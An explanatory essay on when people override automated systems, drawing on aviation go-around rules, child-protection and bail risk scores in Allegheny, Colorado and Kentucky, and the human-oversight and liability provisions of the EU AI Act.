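The go-around rule has an even worse record. An approach is stable if, by a set height such as 1,000 feet, the aircraft is on the right path and near its target speed, with its wheels and flaps in position for landing. If the approach isn't stable, airlines require the pilot to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. The pilot is usually overriding her own plan to land rather than a machine's decision, so the rule is better evidence about triggers than about trust in automation.

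According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and pilots abandon only about 3% of those. In 10,000 approaches, roughly 400 would be unstable, and pilots would go around in about 12 of them and continue the other 388. The foundation, a non-profit, had been studying the problem since 2011. Its figures are at least nine years old, while Eurocontrol's TCAS data are more recent.

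An unstable approach, which triggers the rule, is a real danger. Aviation Week's *Checklist*, which summarises the foundation's work, reports that just over half of the runway excursions in a 16-year study followed a fully stable approach. An excursion is an accident in which the aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway. If nearly half of excursions come from the 4% of approaches that are unstable, an unstable approach is about 20 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion. The two figures come from different data, so the ratio is approximate.

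The trigger is also a poor predictor of excursions. Excursions are rare, so nearly all pilots who continue an unstable approach land safely, and each safe landing makes the rule look more excessive. The rule also misses excursions that follow a stable approach, when the flight becomes unstable only during the landing. The foundation estimated that a decision to go around could have prevented 83% of excursions, but in many of them a check at 1,000 feet would not have prompted that decision.

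Going around also carries risks, and Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* warns that the industry must understand them before it encourages more go-arounds. If pilots always followed the go-around rule, they would make more than 30 times as many go-arounds from unstable approaches as they do now. A fair comparison would have to count the accidents caused by the extra go-arounds as well as the runway excursions they prevented.

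### Why pilots continue

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, the foundation's final report (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), found support for two explanations of why pilots continue unstable approaches. Pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic and saw little risk in continuing, and managers tolerated violations. The report proposed making the criteria more realistic and leaving less to the pilot's judgement at the moment of decision. Pilots would still aim to be stable early in the approach, but the height at which an unstable aircraft must go around would be lower.

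Later that year, Curtis (2017) took related proposals to ICAO. They would change "shall" to "should" in the procedures on the elements of a stable approach. They would also add two standards requiring operators to track how often their pilots complied with the go-around rule and calling on them to set targets. The proposals would loosen part of the wording for pilots but give operators a duty that an inspector could check.

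The two explanations predict different behaviour. If pilots disobey because the trigger is too broad, they should continue when the deviation is small and go around when it is serious. Their disobedience could then improve on the rule, as it would for a water operator who ignored the alarm only in urgent cases. If they disobey because nobody enforces the rule, compliance should depend more on the airline than on the approach, and should rise when managers start monitoring it.

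The 3% compliance rate suggests that continuing an unstable approach has become a habit, because the rate is hard to explain by good judgement alone. Pilots would have to be right to continue 97% of unstable approaches, but nearly half of excursions follow unstable approaches that they continued. Even if the trigger is too broad, pilots also ignore it in some cases where they should go around.

The TCAS data contain another hint that monitoring matters. By the more lenient method, airline pilots followed 59% of commands and business-jet pilots followed 40%. International standards require flight-data monitoring for large airliners, while many business jets are too small to be covered. But the two groups also differ in training, aircraft and how they fly, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of enforcement.

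The explanations also reinforce each other. A manager who thinks the criteria are too strict won't want to discipline a good pilot for a safe landing, and pilots who never hear about their violations will assume the criteria don't matter. Both then treat the go-around rule as what Schauer would call a rule of thumb.

This arrangement is also bad for pilots. A pilot who lands safely from an unstable approach will probably face no questions, but if she runs off the runway, the flight recorder data will show that she broke a written rule. The penalty depends largely on the outcome, as it would under an open standard, but the written rule makes it hard for her to argue that continuing was reasonable, even if most of her colleagues would have done the same.

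An airline could separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. At some bases, it could keep the present criteria and send crews a report after every unstable approach. At others, it could introduce the lower mandatory height without new monitoring. If compliance rose only where crews received reports, lack of enforcement would be the better explanation. A rise under the lower height would be harder to interpret, because fewer approaches would break the new rule even if pilots behaved no differently. The airline would have to compare how often pilots in each group continued approaches that were unstable by both sets of criteria, and count each group's hard landings and runway excursions.

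## Risk scores in child protection and bail, and when officials may depart from them

A pilot can continue an unstable landing without prior approval, but some public agencies are stricter about departures from a rule. A computer scores each case, and a score past a set threshold triggers a default decision. An official who wants to decide otherwise must give a reason or get a supervisor's approval.

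Such a default lets an official accept a score without explanation but requires her to justify an override. This reverses the burden of an override duty, under which she may have to justify accepting a bad score. The cutoff that triggers the default is a bright-line rule, but an open standard usually governs whether her reason for departing is good enough.

Researchers have closely studied two American defaults based on risk scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, the default is to investigate a family with a high score. In Kentucky, the default is for a judge to release a defendant with a low or moderate score without money bail.

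### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Call screeners on Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that summarises hundreds of items from public records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version, which estimated the chance that the county would later place each child outside the home and the chance that someone would report the child again. The tool converted these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score for any child in the case.

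If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the screener also saw the label "mandatory screen-in", but she could still close the case if a supervisor approved.

Before the tool arrived, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the label. Afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%, so the county was mostly choosing different families rather than investigating more of them. Staff still often departed from the default, investigating only 66% of the cases where the label appeared on the screen.

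### A fault in the scores

The 66% and the 71% describe different cases because some labels were wrong. A fault in the database queries had entered zeros for parts of some families' histories, making some scores too low and others too high, mostly by small amounts. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed the incorrect ones.

Screeners caught many of the scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigators often agreed that these families needed help. They opened cases or offered services for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated whatever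 score appeared, even when their placement score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. When the mandatory label appeared by mistake, they still investigated 57% of the time. Needing a supervisor's approval may explain part of this but can't be the main reason, because staff corrected overestimates even less at lower scores, where they needed no approval. They may have been more afraid of missing an abused child than of sending an investigator unnecessarily.

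The doctors in the heart-sound trial did much worse when their AI failed. Allegheny's staff had three advantages over them: they heard what the caller reported, could open the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that all three helped, though they couldn't test this. The last advantage will disappear as the county hires people who have always worked with a score.

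Staff corrected individual cases without discovering the fault common to them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, but might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

The county later fixed the fault and revised the model. By early 2026, counties in Colorado, Pennsylvania and California had introduced such tools. Oregon dropped one in 2022.

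### Racial gaps in investigations

Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of Allegheny County's screening decisions and interviewed the staff. They estimated that if the county had relied on the score alone, the investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children, compared with 9 points under the staff's actual decisions. Staff said they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for weaknesses they knew the score had. The team later confirmed its main finding using updated data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

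A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, since an agency could also narrow it by failing to protect Black children in danger. Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were less clear than their results on disparity.

De-Arteaga and colleagues examined whether staff followed the mandatory default more readily for one race than for another. In the cases that qualified for the label, investigation rates rose for both Black and white children, and slightly more for white children. The rates did not vary with the poverty of the family's neighbourhood. Departures from the default in Allegheny therefore don't seem to have made existing disparities worse.

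### A field experiment in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, directly tested whether a similar tool made children safer, which the evidence above does not establish. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers in a large Colorado county discussed reports about 4,681 children. For randomly chosen families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20. The county set no mandatory threshold, and teams didn't have to consult the score or explain why they departed from it. Teams recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

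Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though that estimate narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The proportion of children with index values in the top 1% fell by 60%. Hospital visits are an imperfect measure of abuse, and the trial found no clear change in repeat reports or removals from home.

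The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more high-scoring families. They seem to have used the score as a summary of the family's history and focused more on what had changed. When they had the score, they were more likely to write notes about custody, siblings and whether a concern was new. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

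The score left out the current allegation, so a fixed threshold would have led to obvious mistakes. It could have been under-inclusive, missing a child with no history and a low score even when the caller clearly described sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. It could also have been over-inclusive, flagging a child with a long history and a high score even when the caller described nothing that the law counts as abuse. Another investigation may also do little for a family that has just had one.

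Grimon and Mills used their data to estimate what a mandatory threshold like Allegheny's would have added. They looked at children who had the top score of 20 but whom teams chose not to investigate. These children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average if their team couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above if it could. A mandate would therefore have helped mainly where staff couldn't see the score. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), so this is modest evidence against a mandate.

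The tool may also have reduced racial bias. Among children with below-median risk scores, teams without access to the score investigated Black children 60 percentage points more often than other children. Teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. The size of this effect is very uncertain, because only 170 Black children took part and some of the comparison groups had as few as 23. Still, the score seems to have narrowed a gap that staff in Colorado had created. This differs from Allegheny, where the score would have widened the gap and staff narrowed it. Grimon and Mills also estimated that the score alone would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families than staff made without it.

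### Kentucky's recommendation to release

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money, called bail, to leave jail before trial. According to The Intercept (2020), in 2011 Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in this decision. The law was part of a package meant to reduce imprisonment and its costs.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the scoring sheet. A court employee asked 12 questions and added up the points, to a maximum of 24. A defendant with another case pending got 7 points, and one with an earlier felony conviction got 1. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The employee told the judge the risk level by telephone, and the judge usually decided within minutes.

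From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for the rest. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough (Albright 2024, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

Legislators recommended release without money bail for people with risk scores below 14. About 90% of cases fell below that line, though judges had previously released people without money bail in only about 32% of cases. Matching the earlier rate would have required a line at 4. Legislators chose 14 because they wanted judges to release more people this way, and no statistical model could have determined how lenient the line should be.

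The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), a study of more than a million Kentucky cases by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, found that even these changes faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial also rose as more defendants were released.

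Bail orders changed more than the release rate did. In low- and moderate-risk cases, Albright found that release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. Some of those defendants would have paid bail and been released anyway, so the new orders saved them money without increasing the number released. But judges still departed from the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered.

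### Who is blamed when a defendant is released

Bail judges are usually blamed only for releasing people they should have jailed. McKay describes Keith White, whom police arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. A judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can know whether he would have come to court if released. But if a released defendant commits a violent crime, the public can find out which judge let him go, and Kentucky's judges face elections.

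Albright argues that the recommendation allowed judges to share this blame with the legislature. In her model, a judge makes the same kind of private calculation as the water operator. If the recommendation halves the judge's blame for a release that ends in misconduct, she will accept twice the chance of misconduct before requiring money bail, even though she has learned nothing new about the defendant.

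Kentucky already calculated risk levels before June 2011, so if the recommendation worked only by giving judges information, it should have changed little. Albright tested this in a dataset of about 131,000 bail decisions by comparing low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which didn't. Only the cases that gained a recommendation showed the large rise in release without money bail.

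The test is imperfect because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. Albright (2025) estimated that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases and, after adjusting for the remaining cases, concluded that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the line.

Albright's most persuasive evidence comes from defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges could see without a score that these defendants were low-risk, but the recommendation still raised their rate of release without money bail by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Giving a reason took seconds, so the effort involved can't explain much of the increase. Her explanation about blame fits better, though nobody measured what the judges feared.

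A recommendation can protect officials who follow it from blame, but it can also expose those who depart from it. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed six people. Part of the criticism was that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. An Allegheny screener who closes a mandatory case takes a similar risk, because if the child is later hurt, the file will show that she and her supervisor rejected the warning.

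### Why one recommendation had unequal effects

Before the Kentucky law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk were released without money bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, but Albright calculated that if judges had followed the recommendation in every case, the overall gap would have been 3.3 points instead of the actual 9.3.

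Most of the racial difference in the law's effect arose because Black and white defendants tended to appear before different judges, rather than because judges treated their own Black and white defendants differently. When Albright compared defendants before the same judge, the difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race, by about 4 points for each additional 10 points in that share.

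An earlier version of the research, from 2019, also found some differences within judges' own caseloads. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise it as showing that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants. But Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different regional trends. The evidence that individual judges used their discretion unfairly is therefore weaker than the evidence that a uniform state policy had unequal results. A Black defendant in a county whose judges ignored the recommendation is disadvantaged either way, but the distinction affects the remedy, because training each judge to treat defendants alike wouldn't help much if the main difference is between courts.

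Some departures also reflect aims that the score omits. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but they were systematically lenient toward young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less blameworthy. A judge can therefore agree with a young defendant's score and still have a good reason to depart from it, even if the departure looks like a mistake when measured by prediction alone.

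### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that policies like these can do harm even when they look protective. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. He argued that promising human oversight makes a faulty tool seem acceptable and reduces scrutiny of it, and that agencies and vendors can blame the official who failed to override the tool.

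Albright gives an example from outside government. Researchers found that a health-care algorithm was less likely to refer Black patients for extra care than equally sick white patients. The company behind it replied that its recommendation was "just one of many data elements" used to select patients. But Albright's bail study found that a recommendation can change decisions considerably even when the person deciding has plenty of other information. Together with Green's argument, her results suggest how no one may end up taking responsibility, because officials can say they followed the recommendation and their agency can say they were free not to.

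The Allegheny study partly counters Green's argument, because it found that experienced staff corrected bad scores in real cases. It also partly supports him, because those corrections limited the damage but left the county with a faulty tool, and they may even have made the fault harder to notice.

Overrides are also a poor remedy for problems in the data. In Colorado, most of the score's predictive power came from families' earlier contact with child protection. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes the concern that authorities watch some families too closely and that tools such as Allegheny's build this excess scrutiny into their scores. When a screener disregards an inflated score, the effects of past surveillance remain in the model.

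Defenders of these tools can answer that officials without a score are biased too, as the Colorado results for low-risk Black children suggest, and that rejecting an imperfect tool could leave families with something worse. Green would allow an algorithm if the agency first showed that it was appropriate and that there was evidence its form of oversight works, and then got public approval. The Colorado trial is a good example of the evidence he asks for, but it supported a tool that staff could freely ignore. It doesn't show that Allegheny's mandatory label or Kentucky's recommendation would pass the same test.

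### What a reason for departing should contain

"Flight risk" is a bad reason for rejecting a low risk score because the score already includes an estimate of the chance that a defendant won't return to court. A judge who gives this reason is disagreeing with the estimate without explaining why. A useful reason would identify something the score left out or got wrong, such as a defendant's threat to leave the state or a mistake in his record. In child protection, "the caller saw a burn on the child's arm" would be a useful reason, unlike "high concern."

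This requirement also fits the evidence about when discretion helps. Allegheny's screeners and the Colorado teams had information their scores lacked, and they seem to have used it well. A judge who hears a short summary over the telephone may know little more than the person who filled in the scoring sheet. Her departures from the score are then more likely to reflect local habit or fear of blame. An agency should still accept reasons based on values, such as a defendant's youth, but it should decide openly which values count, or each court will apply its own.

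A supervisor who reads one reason at a time can't see whether departures follow a pattern. Kentucky could have counted departures by judge and by defendants' race, and would have seen the gap opening within the first year. Counting would also help detect faults, as a hospital's count of disagreements with its AI would. Allegheny's count would have to include investigations of low-scoring families, even though those investigations need no approval.

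An agency also has to decide how to treat an official whose reasonable departure from the score is followed by harm. If she is disciplined whenever a child she didn't refer is hurt, she will stop asking her supervisor to approve departures, and the mandatory label will become binding in practice. The county could instead protect her from discipline if she had checked the records, written down a specific fact supporting her decision and obtained approval before the outcome was known. She would then be roughly as protected when she overrides the score as she already is when she follows it.

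## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Allegheny County and Kentucky each chose a score that triggered a default decision. The EU's AI Act covers many comparable tools, such as systems that rank job applicants, assess claims for benefits or keep a water supply safe, but its general rules on human oversight contain no such score. They require companies to make an override possible but barely specify when the overseer must override the system.

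### The ability to override

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording as of July 2026, which the Act's first amendment left unchanged. Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply a high-risk system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be enabled to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

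These are all powers, so the software company complies with paragraph 4 once the night operator at the water plant has them, even if she watches the chlorine rise and never presses the button.

A court could try to read more into the article. Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and under paragraph 2 oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If operators at every plant kept missing the same fault, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the design did not allow effective oversight. But that finding would be against the software company, and it wouldn't establish the chlorine reading at which an operator should have acted.

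The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, also treats intervention as an ability in its advice on automated decisions. EDPS (2025) defines oversight as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and "having the ability to intervene if necessary". The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. It also warns that many common assumptions about how well people monitor such systems are too optimistic.

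### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to take measures to ensure that it follows the provider's instructions for use. The deployer must also choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Beyond these requirements, it may organise oversight as it likes.

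The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relaxed the Act's requirement that companies do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies now need only take measures to support that knowledge, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, so a utility can't use the change to justify putting an untrained person on the night shift.

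Article 26(5) comes closest to a general override duty. If a deployer has "reason to consider" that a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must notify the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. The Act's definition of a risk comes from EU product-safety law and depends on whether the potential harm goes beyond what people consider "reasonable and acceptable". This is an open standard, so two utilities with the same error reports could reach different conclusions in good faith.

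The utility, not the operator, holds this duty, which concerns the system as a whole. If the system proposes one bad dose, the operator can reject it. The utility then has to decide whether the mistake gives it reason to suspect the system itself, which it can do only if someone passes on the operator's observation. The text requires notification "without undue delay" but sets no separate deadline for suspension. Still, a utility that reported a danger and kept the system running for another four days would have trouble defending itself.

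### Firm rules for identifying people

The Act does set bright-line rules for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. An official who doubts a match can decline to confirm it and doesn't need to override anything, so inaction is safe here, unlike at the water plant.

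A second check helps much less if the second checker copies the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one in 25. If the second checker always repeats the first one's answer, both will confirm one in five. Article 14(5) requires separate verification but doesn't specify how to keep the checkers' judgments independent.

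The rule does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect. However, the exception must come from the law, so an officer can't skip the second check just because she thinks it would take too long.

Article 26(10) imposes a duty to stop using an AI system. Police who use a remote biometric identification system on recorded material to search for a particular suspect must request authorisation from a judge or administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. Another paragraph of Article 26 bars public bodies from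 using a high-risk system that should be registered in the EU's database but is not. An inspector can check for a refusal or a missing entry without judging how well the system works.

### Triggers in the provider's instructions

For most high-risk systems, a trigger would have to come from somewhere else, most directly from the provider's instructions. Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. If the instructions required a water utility's staff to switch to manual dosing whenever two chlorine sensors differed by more than 10%, Article 26(1) would oblige the utility to take measures to ensure that they did. A private company's instruction would then be backed by fines of up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

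Kaplow's reasoning favours having the provider write such a rule, because the provider sees faults at many plants. But the provider also has an interest in blaming its customers. It could set the alarm threshold so low that operators would have to stop the plant several times a night, expect them to ignore the alarm, and cite this after an accident. The Law Commissions had a similar suspicion about companies that make automated cars. A provider whose customers dislike interruptions might instead write only that staff should use their professional judgement. Article 14 requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, but it doesn't require the provider to choose a trigger.

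### The draft technical standard

European technical standards could push providers towards one. They are voluntary, but once the EU has formally recognised a standard under the Act, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The standards bodies originally planned to cover human oversight, logging and transparency in one standard, prEN 18229-1, but have since split it up. In the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Part 1 is titled "Logging", and human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published that draft in August and invited comments until 7 October.

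The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on how much time an overseer has to react, on overload, and on cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, continuous monitoring and interventions triggered by an alert. A bright-line trigger fits the last category, but a provider would have to specify whether an alert only calls for attention or obliges the overseer to act, as a TCAS command to climb obliges a pilot.

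According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the document is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and it isn't specific to any sector. A standard this broad can require a provider to work out how quickly an overseer must react, but it can hardly set both the chlorine limit for a water plant and the point at which a recruiter must reject a ranking.

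### Guidance from Brussels and Madrid

The European Commission must also write guidelines on how to apply the Act, and the 2026 amendment added Article 26 to the subjects they must cover. In May, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) announced that guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers would follow. The draft also noted that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

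Non-binding guidelines could still define a trigger for suspending a system. Member states must take them into account when they set penalties, and on Kaplow's account, a guideline that every inspector is known to follow is close to a rule. The Commission could list events that always give a deployer reason to suspend a system, such as a sensor fault that the provider has already reported at another site. Article 26(5) would then resemble the catalogues that Parchomovsky and Stein describe, which give firm examples and leave other cases open.

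Spain's AI supervision agency has already issued its own non-binding guide, which uses two invented examples, an insulin pump and a system that proposes welfare payments (AESIA, 2025). The agency usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect, even when there are many. In these examples, a doctor has to approve each insulin dose and an official each payment. The agency also calls for a way to switch the system off immediately and a record of both the system's proposal and the human's final decision.

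But AESIA gives no threshold for rejecting a dose or switching off the pump. Under its recommendation, the doctor must approve each dose, but she could still do so without thinking. The guide is also inconsistent about who bears final responsibility. One passage assigns it to people at the provider and the organisation using the system, and another to the people who interact with the system. A doctor worried about becoming a moral crumple zone would want to know which passage her hospital intends to follow.

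Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some companies will have to write an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, including how they will oversee the system and what they will do if a risk materialises. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until January 2027 on a questionnaire for these assessments. A city could use its answers to list the conditions under which staff must intervene, or it could answer that staff will intervene where necessary.

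### A duty to be aware of automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, an unusual requirement that turns a concept from psychology into law. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether a recruiter has ten minutes or twenty seconds for each application.

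They also see difficulties in enforcing a duty of awareness. A recruiter who accepts a bad ranking may have trusted the system too much, or she may have read the applications and agreed with the ranking, and the log could look the same in both cases. Awareness also may not change what she does, just as warnings did little to reduce hindsight bias in mock jurors.

Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should have regulated the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. They propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research. The draft standard moves in that direction, with one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it.

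### Checklists and experiments

People disagree about how much testing the Act should require. In one of two possible futures that Langer and colleagues describe, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether the employer has told the overseer about her tendency to trust the system too much, whether she has been trained on its limits, and whether there is a stop button. The auditor could finish in an afternoon without learning whether the overseer would notice a wrong dose.

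In the other, researchers watch overseers at work for a set period and measure how many faulty outputs they detect and correctly override. This measures what the Act is meant to achieve, but it requires people trained in psychology or a similar field, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Nobody knows how often a company should repeat the study after a software update or a change of staff.

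AESIA's guide proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In one example, an insulin pump proposes an inappropriate dose, and the doctor has to notice the error and enter the right dose. The guide doesn't specify how many errors she must catch to pass, and a short test would give only a rough estimate of her detection rate. If she caught eight out of ten errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A hospital comparing two screen designs, one with which doctors catch 65% of errors and one with which they catch 80%, would need about 140 planted errors for each design to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

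The guide allows forced errors only in test environments, because a planted error in real use could injure someone. This restriction is sensible, but doctors who know they are being tested will probably pay more attention than they do in ordinary work.

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if its results aren't clear enough. The weakness of this compromise is that checklists tend to cover things that are easy to see. An auditor will rarely be unsure whether a stop button exists, so the experiment might never take place. Evidence from daily use would be a better reason to require an experiment, for example if a hospital's records showed that doctors had accepted all of the last 2,000 doses.

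Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any oversight arrangement could pass, because a company can defend it in hindsight as the best possible option. Hindsight can therefore help the employer in an audit, even though it counts against the overseer after an accident.

### Postponed dates

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Annex III includes AI used in employment and critical infrastructure, as National Law Review notes, and the original date for Annex III uses was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties partly because the technical standards and national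 authorities weren't ready.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The date is judged by the first unit of a given type and model, so later copies of an unchanged product are exempt too. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 indefinitely without coming under Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

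### Liability when someone is harmed

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it doesn't create a claim for compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove by having courts presume, in certain cases, a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI did. For the deployer of a high-risk system, the relevant faults included ignoring the instructions and failing to suspend the system when appropriate. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Even if it had passed, it would have done little where an AI only advises, because its recitals excluded harm from a human decision that merely took an AI's advice into account.

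The revised Product Liability Directive, which did pass, covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for injury caused by a defective product even if it wasn't careless. If the product doesn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes a defect, so the lack of a stop button could considerably strengthen a victim's case.

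The directive also does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a defect and someone else's omission, such as an overseer's failure to intervene, together cause an injury. A family poisoned by the dosing system could claim full compensation from the software company, even if the night operator should have stopped the plant. The company might then seek a contribution from the utility under national law. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla had to pay only its own share of the compensation.

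Claims against the utility or the operator depend mostly on national negligence law. A German court would ask whether they had taken the care the situation required, which is an open standard. The provider's instructions or a technical standard wouldn't bind the court, but they would give it a benchmark set before the accident, much as Rachlinski recommended.

German labour law also limits what employees owe their employer for mistakes. They generally owe nothing for slight negligence and part of the loss for ordinary negligence, but may owe all of it for gross negligence. A written trigger could increase the operator's liability, since a court would more readily find gross negligence if the operator ignored an alarm than if they misjudged what was necessary.

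### A recruiter who follows a faulty ranking

Suppose that in 2028 a German retailer buys a new AI system to rank applicants for a management job. Of the 400 applicants, 160 are women. A fault makes the system treat parental leave as missing experience. The recruiter invites the top 40 for interviews, and only six of them are women. If men and women were equally qualified, a fair ranking would put about 16 women in the top 40, and six or fewer less than once in a thousand times. One of the rejected women sues.

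Her best claim is against the retailer. Under EU equality law, an applicant has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer then has to disprove it. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that liability for sex discrimination in hiring can't depend on proof of fault, so the retailer can't avoid liability by blaming the software. The retailer may also have breached EU data-protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court treated a credit score as such a decision where a lender relied on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking that the recruiter simply copied.

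The retailer could also face a fine under the AI Act. The authorities would argue that six women out of 40 gave the retailer reason to consider the system a risk to fundamental rights, and that it should have suspended the system.

The software company could be fined too if its design prevented effective oversight, and the retailer might sue it for breach of contract. But the applicant would get no compensation from the company under the Product Liability Directive, which covers death, injury and damage to property or data. The directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses by themselves.

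The recruiter is unlikely to owe the applicant anything, and the AI Act's fines are aimed at companies, but she could lose her job or have to reimburse part of the retailer's loss if she was negligent. If her manual told her to override the ranking "if necessary", the retailer could say that anyone would have noticed a list with so few women. She could answer that she was reading one application at a time and had no reason to count. The retailer's argument will sound more convincing after a lawsuit than it would have when she was reading the applications.

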